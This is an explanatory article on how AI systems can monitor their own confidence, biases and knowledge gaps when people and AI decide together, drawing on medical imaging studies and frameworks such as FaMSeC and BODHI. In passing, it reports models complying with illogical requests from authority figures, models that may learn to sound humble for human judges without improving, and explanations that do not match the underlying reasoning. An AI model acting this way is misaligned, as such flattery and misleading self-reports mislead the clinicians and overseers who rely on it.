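# How AI systems can monitor their own biases and knowledge limits when people and AI decide together

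## What does it mean for an AI system to monitor its own limits?

Doctors, lenders, recruiters and many others now make decisions with the help of artificial intelligence (AI). Some of these systems are predictive models, which learn from past cases to assign a number or a label to a new one, such as the chance that a borrower will default. Others are language models, which learn from large amounts of text and answer in words. Both make mistakes, and a wrong answer often looks just like a right one. One proposed remedy is self-monitoring, in which the system tracks how reliable, biased and well informed its outputs are, and acts on the result. Self-monitoring matters most for hybrid decisions, to which a person and an AI system both contribute, because someone has to judge in each case how much weight the system's output deserves.

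Chest X-rays of children show the difficulty. Shin, Son and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults*, tested commercial software meant for patients of 19 and over on 2,273 X-rays of patients aged 18 or under, all from one South Korean hospital. The software marks suspicious areas and gives each a percentage score for the probability that something is there. A paediatric radiologist then accepted or rejected its findings. On the X-ray of a four-month-old girl, the software marked a nodule and a consolidation (lung tissue filled with something other than air), with a score of 88%. The X-ray showed no disease. The software had marked her thymus, a gland behind the breastbone that is large in infants and shrinks later. The X-ray of a 17-month-old boy who did have pneumonia scored 91%. The radiologist, who had eleven years' experience and access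 to the children's records, could tell the two cases apart. A less experienced doctor, alone on a night shift, could not have used the scores to do so, because they were nearly identical.

### Bias, data quality and missing expertise

Nothing in the 88% figure showed that the patient was more than eighteen years too young for the software. A system that monitored itself might have flagged this, but only if it tracked the right kind of problem. The system may lack expertise because the patient or the disease lies outside what it learned. The data may be poor because of a blurred picture, a missing test result or a wrong entry. Or the system may be biased, which here means that it treats patients unequally, such as by missing more disease in one group than in another.

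In the girl's case, the system lacked expertise. The image was good enough for a radiologist to read. A check for bias among adults could have found none, since it would have included no infants. The gap in expertise was also fairly narrow. When Shin and colleagues set aside findings of an enlarged heart, for which doctors apply different standards to infants and adults, children aged two or under accounted for 81.5% of the wrong diagnoses. Without those children and the heart findings, accuracy rose from 87.5% to 96.9%, about what the vendor reports for adults. Other software shows the same pattern. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies that tested adult-trained systems on children. All but two reported worse results, and the results were worst for the youngest children.

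Software can also lack expertise in a disease, not just in an age group. Agarwal, Rau and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, tested the same software on 958 children aged 2 to 14. For a ten-year-old with a history of bone cancer in a rib, it marked the right place with a score of 73% but mislabelled the abnormality as consolidation, fibrosis and nodule, the closest matches among the ten findings it can report. Over the whole group, though, it did well, scoring an X-ray with a relevant finding above one without in 94% of comparisons. Software can still be right about an unfamiliar kind of patient, so withholding its output for everyone under 19 would lose a good deal of useful advice.

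Poor data can spoil the output of an otherwise capable system. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) address this problem in *DeepMonitoring*. They had earlier built a system that detects keratitis, an inflammation of the cornea, in photographs of the eye. It scored an eye with keratitis above one without it in 97.3% of comparisons on 300 good smartphone pictures, but in 84.9% on 300 poor ones. They added a second model that identifies the fault (out of focus, too bright, too dark, eye badly positioned, eyelid in the way) so that whoever holds the phone can retake the picture. The person may not spot the problem unaided, because a doctor who can read a slightly blurred scan has little reason to suspect that the software cannot. *Prostate MRI quality improvement*, a roadmap from a working group of radiologists, observes that diagnostic AI often depends on image quality more than human readers do,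 since experience helps people to compensate, though it adds that the effect on AI needs more study.

An AI system can be biased even when it has good images and performs as well as experts. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested CheXzero, a model that learned to interpret chest X-rays from the written reports that accompany them. On a set of 666 X-rays, it did as well as or better than three radiologists at spotting three conditions. But the rate at which it missed disease varied more between groups of patients than the radiologists' rate did. The radiologists read the same images, so image quality can't fully explain the difference. In the largest dataset, the model was more likely to classify ill patients as healthy if they were female, Black or aged 18 to 40.

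*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested three language models on 286 cases, each in eight versions that varied the patient's race and sex. There were ten significant differences in accuracy between groups with basic prompts, and none with prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

The three problems overlap. For example, software that has learned nothing about infants is less accurate for infants than for adults, which is also unequal treatment by age. Distinguishing the problems is still useful because they call for different responses. An operator can retake a poor picture, and a specialist can stand in where the software lacks expertise. Finding bias takes the records of many patients, because it does not show in any single X-ray.

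### Monitoring and control

Noticing a problem is different from acting on it. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) makes this distinction for human memory. It describes an object level, which learns and recalls, and a meta-level, which keeps a model of how the object level is doing. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta-level, and control is the flow back down that changes what the object level does. One can exist without the other, as in a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but no power over it. People are not especially good at using the two together. In an experiment that the chapter recounts, researchers told participants to keep studying each item until they were sure of recalling it, and the participants later recalled 49%.

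For an AI system, monitoring means forming an estimate, such as that an answer is 60% likely to be right, that a picture is too dark, or that a patient is unlike those in the training data. Control means acting on that estimate. The system can warn the user, ask for more input (such as a sharper picture), abstain (decline to answer) or defer (pass the case to a person or another system). *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) gives a clinical example in which a system may need to answer "I don't know" and direct the case to a clinician because the evidence conflicts, key information about the patient is missing or the question is out of scope. For the four-month-old girl, even a simple rule with no estimate of confidence would have been enough. It would have compared her age with the software's age limit and sent the X-ray to a paediatric radiologist without a score.

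Psychologists call the monitoring and control of one's own thinking metacognition, and AI researchers have borrowed the word loosely. Liu and colleagues find no clear definition for language models, and note that many papers use the term for any system that reflects on its output and revises it. Here it refers only to a function, not to conscious introspection. Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026) use it the same way in *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, to mean a capacity to monitor, evaluate, control and adapt. A system's confidence can track its accuracy without the system being aware of anything. Ji and colleagues also count monitoring as metacognitive only if its result is available for later evaluation or control, so a confidence score that nothing can use does not qualify.

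*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the evidence for monitoring and for control is not equally strong, and recent experiments suggest that control is weaker. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) had nine language models rate their chance of success before and after answering. Higher ratings went with higher accuracy, but the amount of reasoning did not consistently follow the ratings. The researchers then added external control with a small classifier, fitted on 100 practice problems, that used the two ratings to decide whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 should stop or try again. Accuracy on 1,859 questions rose from 48.3% to 56.9%. Part of that gain came from extra attempts, which raised the cost per question from $0.29 to $0.78. Extra attempts don't explain all of it, because making four attempts at every question and combining them cost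 $1.42 and reached only 53.7%.

In *MIRROR*, Wang (2026) reports a similar gap in 16 models. Without outside control, the models answered wrongly in 60% of the task components that fell in their weak subjects. Giving them their own scores by subject made no significant difference. An external router, which used those scores to restrict what the models could do alone, cut the figure to 14.3%. This somewhat overstates the router's benefit, because Wang does not count abstentions or handovers as failures. A router that handed over every component would have a failure rate of zero, although someone else would still have to do the work.

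### Who decides

What counts as good control depends on how the person and the system share the work. Often the system gives a recommendation, perhaps with a confidence score, and the person accepts or overrides it, as the radiologist did. In other arrangements, the system decides some cases and passes the rest to a person. A lender's model might settle the clear applications and send the doubtful ones to a loan officer. A person can also supervise many automated decisions, examining few of them closely and stepping in when something looks wrong. Cao and colleagues see people's role moving in this direction, from solving problems step by step to steering the systems that solve them.

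The person needs something different in each arrangement. When the system advises, the person must be able to understand how confident it is about the case at hand. When the system hands doubtful cases to a person, it needs a sound threshold, because nobody looks at the cases it wrongly keeps. A supervisor needs an alarm that does not go off too often. In practice the arrangements overlap. Triage software sorts X-rays by urgency, so a radiologist may still read every one, but the software's ordering affects which patients wait. Laborie and colleagues note that in 2022 the American College of Radiology warned about triage tools trained on adults, out of concern that they push important findings in children down the queue.

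When a person makes the final decision, they can accept the AI system's advice when it is wrong (overreliance) or ignore it when it is right (underreliance). In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a study of diagnosing genetic syndromes from faces, correct AI predictions made participants more likely to replace a wrong first answer with the right one. Wrong predictions either had no significant effect or misled them. Urging people to trust a system more, or less, reduces one error but increases the other, so people need to know which answers to doubt if they are to reduce both.

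### Calibration and sensitivity

Whether a confidence score can show them that depends on two properties. Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. In a well-calibrated system, 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. Sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is commonly measured by the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, caution that the most common AUC in machine learning measures something else, such as how well a score separates patients who have a disease from patients who do not. The comparisons of X-rays and eye photographs above use that more common AUC.

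A system that is right in 80 of 100 cases and attaches 80% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated. But its AUC is 0.5, because every comparison between a right answer and a wrong one is a tie, and a doctor who uses it cannot tell which 20 cases to check. A second system is also right in 80 cases, but gives 95% confidence when it is right and 65% when it is wrong. Its average confidence is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 65% = 89%, nine points above its accuracy, so it is overconfident on average. Yet its AUC is 1, because the right answer has the higher confidence in all 80 × 20 = 1,600 pairs of a right answer and a wrong one. The doctor can find the 20 wrong answers by checking the cases marked 65%.

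The difference matters a lot to a competent user. Suppose the doctor alone would be right 70% of the time, on the system's hard cases as well as its easy ones, and has learned what the scores mean. With the system that always gives 80%, the doctor does best by following it every time, and gets 80 decisions right. With the system that varies its confidence, the doctor can accept the 80 answers marked 95%, all of which are right, and decide the other 20 alone, getting 14 of them right, for a total of 94. A doctor with no skill at the task would end up near 80 with either system, because they could do little to correct its errors. This example is the limiting case of Li and Steyvers's general model, and they also found in an experiment that people decide better with a more sensitive assistant.

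Real systems fall between these extremes. Li and Steyvers model confidence, on a log-odds scale, as two bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong. Then AUC = Φ(d/√2), where d is the distance between the curves' centres in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Curves with centres one standard deviation apart give an AUC of about 0.76.

Developers can often repair calibration afterwards. They take cases with known outcomes, check how often the system was right at each level of confidence, and adjust the scores to match. Platt scaling, a standard method, does this by fitting a smooth curve. In the example, 95% becomes 100% and 65% becomes 0%, which removes the overconfidence. The repair works only while new cases resemble the old ones, so there is no reason to expect that a curve fitted on adults would have helped with the four-month-old girl.

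Relabelling can't help separate right answers from wrong ones in the system that always gives 80%, because all 100 answers will still share the same number. Any relabelling that keeps the scores in the same order preserves every comparison between right and wrong answers, so the AUC doesn't change. Better sensitivity requires new information, and Li and Steyvers note that it typically requires changes to the model's design or training. An extra signal can supply a little of that information from outside. In a sample diagnosis from Cao and colleagues, a classifier that combined the ratings from before and after answering had a calibration error of 0.087, compared with 0.112 for the later rating alone, but its AUC was only slightly higher, at 0.757 compared with 0.745.

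The evidence is mixed on whether more accurate models also have better sensitivity. Li and Steyvers compared 102 variants of open language models on a reading test and found that accuracy and AUC rose together, with a correlation of 0.84. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, found nearly the reverse in 20 newer models, which had to keep or withdraw each answer after giving it. GLM-5 ranked first in accuracy but ninth in how selectively it withdrew wrong answers, while Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked thirteenth in accuracy and second in selectivity. Five models kept almost all their answers, whether right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers, although nearly all of those that Cacioli scored for accuracy were correct.

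The two studies measured different things, which may explain much of the conflict. Li and Steyvers computed confidence from the probabilities that the models assign to each possible answer, which measures only monitoring. Cacioli recorded what the models did, which depends on control as well. Cacioli interprets the habit of keeping every answer as monitoring without control, but the test cannot establish that, because a model that never withdraws an answer may estimate its errors and fail to use the estimate, or may not estimate them at all.

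## What have people proposed that such a system should do?

Proposals for self-monitoring range from formulas that score a delivery truck's chances of success before it sets off to instructions that make a medical chatbot ask more questions. They differ in what the system tracks, how it tracks it and how much it acts on the result.

### Scoring a task before it starts

Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC) is a framework for autonomous systems such as robots and self-driving vehicles. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, explain it with a driverless truck that delivers doughnuts across a town while a motorcycle gang tries to steal them. Sensors along the roads give some idea of where the gang is. A supervisor who knows little about the software has to decide before each trip whether to let the truck go. FaMSeC would give the supervisor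 five scores, one for each of these factors:

| Factor | What it assesses | What would change the truck's score |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome assessment | Whether the likely results are good enough | A tighter deadline lowers it |
| Solver quality | Whether the planning method is good enough for the task | Sampling more possible futures raises it |
| Model quality | Whether the software's model matches the real world | A more detailed model of movement raises it |
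| Alignment quality | Whether the software has translated the user's wishes correctly | Unclear instructions lower it |
| Past experience | How the system has done on similar tasks | Earlier failures on the same roads lower it |

Separate scores are useful because the supervisor can respond differently depending on which one is low. If solver quality is low, the supervisor could give the software more time to plan. If solver quality is high but outcome assessment is low, more planning won't help much, so it makes more sense to delay the trip or relax the deadline.

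The software represents the trip as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of multi-step tasks. The model contains the possible positions of the truck and the gang, the actions open to the truck, the probability that each action leads from one situation to another, and a reward for each step. In the example, the truck loses 100 points for every step on the road and 1,000 if the gang catches it, and gains 1,000 on arrival. A planning program called a solver looks for the policy (a rule that gives an action for every situation) with the highest expected total reward.

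Israelsen and colleagues reject that expected reward as a confidence score because a policy that is always mediocre can have the same average as one that is usually excellent and sometimes disastrous. The points are also arbitrary, since doubling all of them would leave the truck's behaviour unchanged. FaMSeC instead compares the likely outcomes with a standard that the supervisor or another evaluator chooses.

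To compute outcome assessment, the software simulates the trip many times and records how far each run beats the standard or falls short of it. Let G be the average gain, counting runs that fall short as zero, and S the average shortfall, counting runs that meet the standard as zero. In its simplest form, the score is

outcome assessment = (G − S) / (G + S).

The score runs from −1, when every run falls short, to 1, when none does. Suppose the truck has to arrive within 60 minutes. In 80 of 100 simulated runs it takes 50 minutes, and in the other 20 it takes 90 because it has to avoid the gang. Then G = 0.8 × 10 = 8 and S = 0.2 × 30 = 6, so the score is 2/14, or about 0.14. With a limit of 75 minutes, G is 20, S is 3 and the score is about 0.74. The truck is on time in 80% of the runs under both limits, but its late arrivals are less late under the looser one.

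This makes sense if a long delay is worse than a short one. But the score is not a probability of success, and a supervisor who read 0.14 as a 14% chance would be badly misled. The score would also be 1, its maximum, if the truck arrived early in every run, whether by one minute or by half an hour, because S would be zero in both cases.

Solver quality uses a similar comparison to assess the planning instead of the outcome. It measures how close the solver's policy comes to a benchmark for the task. Working out the best action for every possible situation often takes too long, so solvers approximate. The truck's solver, Monte Carlo tree search, explores a sample of possible futures and finds better policies the longer it runs. The calculations for both factors use simulated behaviour and surrogate models, which are statistical models that predict performance without a full computation.

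Both scores are calculated as if the software's model of the world were correct. If the gang rides faster than it does in the model, the simulated trips will go too well and outcome assessment will be too high. A system for reading X-rays would have the same problem if it judged an infant's chest by a model of adult chests. Model quality and past experience could reveal such errors, but Israelsen and colleagues compute only outcome assessment and solver quality, which they test in simulations of the delivery task. They consider the other three factors harder and outline ideas for them.

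A simpler approach is to check the designers' assumptions one at a time, for example with a rule that compares a patient's age with the software's age limit. Israelsen and colleagues object that a complex system rests on too many assumptions to list, and that designers can't foresee which of them will fail. They offer FaMSeC as a complement to such checks. For now, FaMSeC also needs these checks, because a crude age check covers a case that the two working scores would miss.

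FaMSeC also leaves most of the control to people. The truck's software reports its scores but does not use them to improve its plan. Reporting the scores helps a supervisor who can stop the trip, but it would be of little use in a system that decides most cases unsupervised.

### Seeking input and deferring to others

FaMSeC requires a task with a usable model and outcomes that someone can rank, and many decisions have neither. In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026) call a problem intractable if, for example, its goals conflict and can't be weighed on a common scale, nobody can list the possible outcomes, or the situation is very unlike past experience. They argue that people manage such problems through wisdom, and that AI systems particularly lack the metacognitive part of it.

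Their account builds on the distinction between an object level and a meta-level. At the object level, people use rules of thumb, stories about how a situation is likely to unfold, and formal tools such as risk scores. At the meta-level, they manage these strategies by finding the information a strategy needs (input-seeking), choosing between strategies that lead to different answers (conflict resolution), and checking whether a strategy's result is plausible before anyone acts on it (outcome monitoring).

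Each process would have applied to the X-ray of the four-month-old girl, in which software for adults marked a healthy thymus as disease. Input-seeking would have retrieved her age. Conflict resolution would have weighed the 88% score against the rule that the software is not for children. Outcome monitoring would have checked whether the marked area could be normal in an infant.

Johnson and colleagues describe several habits of mind that support these processes. Intellectual humility is awareness of what one does and does not know. Epistemic deference is willingness to accept another person's expertise. In their example, Daphne, a world-class cardiologist, doesn't understand a patient's symptoms. She recognises this, which is humility, and consults a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better. She then considers whether anything unusual about the patient makes the colleague's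 knowledge less relevant, and adopts his view, which is deference.

Daphne checks whether her colleague's expertise applies. A system that deferred without this check would give way to anyone who sounded sure. This is a real risk with language models. The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers look to create a more ‘humble’ AI* reports that when an authority figure makes an illogical medical request, some models comply in up to 100% of cases. Johnson and colleagues also warn that an AI system could overestimate people's abilities. It might then pass a case to someone who is no better placed to decide it.

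The proposal also covers bias, meaning outputs that are systematically wrong in a predictable direction. A wise system would examine its training data, find the groups or situations that the data covers badly, perhaps request more data, and correct for whatever caused the distortion. This is the most ambitious part of the proposal and the least worked out. A trained model usually cannot look up its training data. Even if it could, it would need outside figures on who should be represented to count the people who are missing.

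Researchers have suggested some concrete ways to build such a system, though they call them speculative. The system could pause at set points and, if its confidence fell below a threshold learned from earlier cases, try again or seek outside verification. It could rate the reliability of each information source and lower the rating when the source led to errors. Several independent systems could question one another's answers. A system could also replay past cases when idle and update its calibration.

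Training is harder, because the usual methods reward a model for its answer and not for how it got there. A model might learn to sound humble because human judges prefer it, without getting better at recognising the limits of its knowledge. Johnson and colleagues suggest giving a model test cases, asking for both its strategy and its answer, and rewarding it only if both are right. But they also cite evidence that models' explanations often don't match the reasoning behind their answers, so a model could state the right strategy without having used it. Their paper, *Imagining and building wise machines*, is an opinion article and doesn't test any of these designs.

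### Uncertainty and curiosity in medicine

BODHI ("Bridging, Open, Discerning, Humble, Inquiring") applies similar ideas to medical AI. Its developers belong to MIT Critical Data, an international consortium led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Beyond overconfidence* (Cajas Ordóñez, Castro and colleagues, 2026) introduces BODHI with HECTOR, a fictional system that reads the chest X-ray of a 78-year-old. HECTOR puts the probability of pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) at 72%, give or take 11 percentage points. When the doctor disagrees, HECTOR highlights the area where its reading is uncertain and warns that it was trained mostly on younger patients.

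That last warning could have prevented the confusion over the infant's thymus. To give it accurately, a system needs a record of who was in its training data and a way to compare each new patient with them. *Beyond overconfidence* calls for such a comparison, along with calibrated confidence and rules for passing difficult cases to people, but the paper is theoretical and reports no data.

*An Engineering Framework for Curiosity Driven and Humble AI in Clinical Decision Support* (Arslan, Benke and colleagues, *BMJ Health & Care Informatics*, March 2026) breaks uncertainty down into dimensions that depend on the task, and uses the result to restrict how the model may respond. One component, the Epistemic Virtue Score, makes a model evaluate its own certainty and checks that its confidence allows for the uncertainty and complexity of the case, according to MIT News' *How to create "humble"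 AI*. If confidence exceeds what the evidence supports, the system can pause, flag the mismatch, request a particular test or piece of medical history, or recommend a specialist.

A second component, the Virtue Activation Matrix, turns the assessment into a type of response. It sorts cases by the model's confidence and by clinical complexity, which gives four quadrants. MIT Critical Data's *BODHI Framework* names them as follows:

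| | Simple case | Complex case |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | Proceed and monitor | Watchful and alternatives: stay alert and consider other explanations |
| Low confidence | Clarify and review: ask questions and acknowledge doubt | Escalate and reframe: refer the case to a human expert |

The matrix is only as reliable as the confidence estimates it uses. If a model is confident but wrong about a case that looks simple, the case is assigned to "proceed and monitor", the quadrant with the least protection. The infant's X-ray, with its score of 88%, might well have been placed there.

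The axes have also changed. *Beyond overconfidence* used complexity and clinical stakes, so a case with more potential for harm called for more restraint, however simple it looked. The matrix now uses confidence instead of stakes, so a simple but dangerous case no longer stands out in it. The prompt partly makes up for this by having the model list danger signs separately.

The researchers use that prompt to put BODHI into practice with existing language models, without retraining them. PyPI's *BODHI*, the software's page in a public library of Python code, describes its two passes. In the first pass, the model writes a private analysis under five headings: its assessment, its uncertainties, the information it needs, danger signs and safe advice. In the second pass, the model receives the original message and this analysis, and writes the reply, with instructions to ask the listed questions,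 express the uncertainties, include the warnings and give the safe recommendations. A sample reply to someone with chest pain includes a question about whether the person is short of breath.

### What the BODHI test measured

Arslan and colleagues tested BODHI on 200 written cases from HealthBench Hard, the difficult part of a set of health conversations called HealthBench. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, OpenAI researchers developed the full set with 262 physicians across 60 countries. Arslan and colleagues used two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, and ran the same cases five times, each with a different random seed, which fixes the chance element in a model's output.

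With BODHI, the share of responses that contained appropriate clarifying questions rose from 7.8% to 97.3% for GPT-4.1-mini and from zero to 73.5% for GPT-4o-mini. The benchmark's overall quality score rose by 16.6 percentage points for GPT-4.1-mini and 2.2 for GPT-4o-mini.

The rise in questions is less impressive because the prompt requires them. The model must list questions in the first pass and put them to the user in the second. A later version on PyPI has "actively ask" in capital letters. The result shows that these models can follow such an instruction, but not that they can tell when a question is needed. A comparison with a one-line instruction to ask about missing information would help show how much the analysis and the matrix add.

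A model that asks questions in 97.3% of its replies also gives little sign of which cases are uncertain, much like the system that attaches 80% confidence to every answer. The questions may still be good ones, and asking nearly every time may have been right because all the cases were difficult. But the matrix is meant to let routine cases through with little interruption, and a test on difficult cases cannot show whether it does. A better test would mix easy and difficult cases and count needless questions as well as missed ones.

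The gain in overall quality is better evidence, since a prompt can't raise the score just by asking for a higher one. But HealthBench rewards seeking context, so part of the gain may come from the same questions. GPT-4.1-mini also started very low, scoring 2.5% without BODHI and 19.1% with it, according to The Brighter Side of News. On HealthBench Hard, OpenAI reports 31.6% for o3 and 46.2% for GPT-5-thinking. The comparison is rough, because BODHI was tested on only 200 of the benchmark's 1,000 cases, but it suggests that using a more capable model helps at least as much as prompting for humility.

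Early results from the developers suggest a smaller benefit where models already do well. PyPI lists a rise from 85.0% to 88.3% on HealthBench Consensus, which uses only criteria that at least two physicians had validated, and from 0.0% to 24.2% on HealthBench Hard. Part of the difference is unavoidable, because a score of 85% leaves less room to improve.

One score, communication quality, fell by about 12 points for both models. The researchers consider this acceptable for the sake of caution, and suggest that the benchmark may penalise behaviour that makes medical AI safer. They could be right, but the replies may also have been harder to use, and only people who have to act on them can judge that.

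The effect sizes need careful interpretation. Arslan and colleagues report a Cohen's d of 11.56 for GPT-4.1-mini's overall quality and 16.38 for its clarifying questions. Cohen's d divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary. Psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large. A gain of 16.6 points with a d of 11.56 implies a standard deviation of only 16.6 / 11.56 ≈ 1.4 points, but scores for 200 different medical cases would vary far more.

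The clarifying questions allow a more exact check because a response either contains an appropriate question or doesn't. If 7.8% of responses contain one in one condition and 97.3% in the other, the standard deviation across responses is about 0.22, and d is about 0.895 / 0.22, or roughly 4. The reported value is four times as large. The most likely explanation is that the calculation used the averages of the five runs, which barely differ because every run covers the same 200 cases. If so, the huge values mean that the average result is very repeatable, not that the typical patient's answer improved enormously. Five runs through 200 cases also provide less evidence than 1,000 different cases would.

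No clinicians used BODHI in this test, and no patients were involved. The researchers next plan to build it into systems based on MIMIC, a large hospital database, and introduce it to clinicians in a Boston-area hospital group. MIT Critical Data labels the humility and curiosity modules "validated", but "preliminary", its description of the results behind them, fits the evidence better.

### What monitoring costs and who can use it

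Every check takes computing time, and an unnecessary question takes a doctor's. Chuprov, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper that argues for metacognition as a general principle of AI design, build this cost into their proposal. A controller would look at each case and choose how to handle it, for example with a small, cheap model or a large, expensive one. The aim is to minimise

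average (error + α × cost of handling the case) + β × complexity of the controller,

where α and β express how much the designer cares about each kind of cost. A controller is worth having only if it saves more on individual cases than it costs to run.

One objection is that rationing computing has little point because it keeps getting cheaper. Chuprov and colleagues reply that monitoring uncertainty should make a system more robust at any scale. Another objection is that a system could produce several answers and pick the best, but they reply that this costs more and is often too slow for real-time decisions. The experiment by Cao and colleagues supports them on cost, since selective retries outperformed four attempts at every question for little more than half the price.

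The monitor can also be wrong. Chuprov and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that even an accurate error detector can make a system worse overall if the system has no good way to choose a replacement answer. When people and AI decide together, a person can supply the replacement, which is a good reason to connect the detector to a person who is likely to choose a better answer.

Their own example is federated learning, in which several organisations, such as hospitals, train a shared model without pooling their records. A central server compares each participant's update with the others and can reject updates that look anomalous or give them less weight. This protects the model from corrupted data and deliberate attacks, but it can also exclude harmless participants. A children's hospital in a network of adult hospitals might look anomalous because its patients are different, and rejecting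 its updates would leave the model with even less information about children.

Ji and colleagues, whose position paper also appeared in 2026, put more weight on what happens after the system produces a warning. They distinguish the purpose of monitoring, the procedure that carries it out, and the setting in which people use the result, including the interface, the workflow and the rules about who is accountable. The same warning can help, be ignored or encourage overreliance, depending on the setting. For example, HECTOR's warning that it was trained on younger patients is of little use to a doctor on a night shift who has no specialist to call.

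### Which problems the proposals cover

The proposals cover missing expertise most fully. Several also cover poor or missing data, usually by having the system request more. Bias, in the sense of unequal treatment, gets much less attention. An evaluator could include fairness among the outcomes that FaMSeC compares with a standard, but the delivery example leaves it out. BODHI's developers hold workshops where they ask data scientists, clinicians and patients whether a dataset leaves anyone out, so people do the checking before the system exists.

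This is partly because BODHI's prompt covers one conversation at a time and outcome assessment covers one task, while unequal treatment is visible only across many patients.

| Proposal | Bias (unequal treatment) | Data quality | Missing expertise | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaMSeC | Only if an evaluator sets a fairness standard | Partly, through model quality, which has no working calculation yet | Yes, but the most relevant factors have no working calculation yet | Two of five factors, in simulation |
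| Wise machines | Yes, by examining training data | Yes, by seeking missing input and rating sources | Yes, through humility and deference | No |
| BODHI | Mainly through workshops for developers | Yes, by asking for missing information | Yes, by expressing doubt and referring cases to experts | The prompt only, on 200 written cases |
| Chuprov and colleagues' controller | Not directly | Yes, by detecting anomalous data | Yes, by detecting unfamiliar cases | A case study in federated learning |
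| Ji and colleagues' framework | Not directly | Yes, by checking whether the evidence is sufficient | Yes, by seeking support or passing the case on | No |

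## How can a system estimate whether its answer is right?

Most of these proposals depend on an estimate of how likely an answer is to be right. A system can get this estimate in four main ways. It can use the probabilities it already computes, state its confidence when asked, answer the same question several times and compare the answers, or learn from past results to predict its own errors.

| Method | Cost | Access needed | Typical failure |
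|---|---|---|---|
| Class or token probabilities | Almost nothing | The probabilities, which some providers hide | Overconfidence; hard to interpret for long answers |
| Stated confidence | A few extra words | None | Ratings that are coarse or unrelated to accuracy |
| Agreement between answers | Several answers per question, plus a comparison of their meanings | None | Misses errors that the model repeats |
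| Trained predictor | Thousands of questions with known answers, then little per question | The model's internal values | Misses repeated errors on topics far from its training questions |

### Reading the probabilities

A model that sorts cases into classes starts by giving each class a raw score. A formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. If "pneumonia" scores 2 and "no pneumonia" scores 0, the probability of pneumonia is e² / (e² + e⁰) = 7.39 / 8.39, or 88%.

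This calculation doesn't guarantee that 88% of such answers are right. Doubling the scores to 4 and 0 would leave the diagnosis unchanged but raise its probability to 98%. A model whose training has enlarged its scores in this way is overconfident. Developers can often correct this by recalibrating the model.

A language model calculates a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that it might write next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so two tokens at 90% and 80% give 72%. Long answers can therefore get low probabilities even when they are right. Twenty tokens at 95% each give only 36%. Developers can average the token probabilities instead, but the average can hide one doubtful token, such as a digit in a drug dose. The model may also divide its probability between "iron deficiency" and "lack of iron", which mean the same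 thing, so each phrase gets only part of the probability for that answer.

These probabilities tend to be less reliable in finished products than in newly trained models. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a large body of text. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) notes that models at this stage are fairly well calibrated. Developers then train the model to give helpful answers. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), this second stage often makes the probabilities more extreme and rewards confident answers whether or not they are right.

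### Asking the model how sure it is

Anyone who can question a language model can also ask it for a numerical estimate of its confidence in the answer. But the model generates that estimate the same way it generates any other text, and the estimate need not match the probabilities behind the answer.

Results differ widely between studies. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, asked ten small models to estimate their chance of answering a multiple-choice question correctly before they answered it. The estimates had almost no relation to accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, had GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 make simple judgements about sentences and rate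 their confidence from 1 to 5. These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones. Larger models may be better at this, but the second study's task also differed. Each question had only two possible answers, and the models gave their rating with the answer rather than before it.

Even useful ratings can be coarse. On one task, Mistral's model used essentially only two of the scale's five points. Servajean and Servajean also cite evidence that the number of points affects how well a model's ratings work, so a developer has to test the exact question the system will use.

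### Comparing several answers

Asking a system the same question several times can expose a guess, because the answers may disagree. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* describes asking a widely used chatbot for the title of a researcher's doctoral dissertation. The chatbot confidently gave three different titles, all of them wrong. A reader might have believed one title alone, but would have doubted it after seeing the other two.

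Semantic entropy turns this idea into a number. The system samples several answers to the same question, with some randomness in the choice of words. It then groups the answers by meaning, usually with the help of a language model that checks whether each of two answers implies the other. Finally, it computes the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

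H = −Σ p × log₂ p,

where p is the share of answers in each group.

Suppose a doctor asks a model ten times what is causing a patient's anaemia. Three answers are "iron deficiency", two are "lack of iron" and one is "low iron stores". Two more are "vitamin B12 deficiency", one is "too little B12" and one is "thalassaemia", an inherited blood disorder. These six wordings have three meanings, with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The semantic entropy, calculated from these shares, is 0.44 + 0.52 + 0.33 ≈ 1.3 bits. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same and 3.3 if all ten had different meanings. Entropy calculated from the six wordings would be about 2.4 bits, making the model look much less certain than it is.

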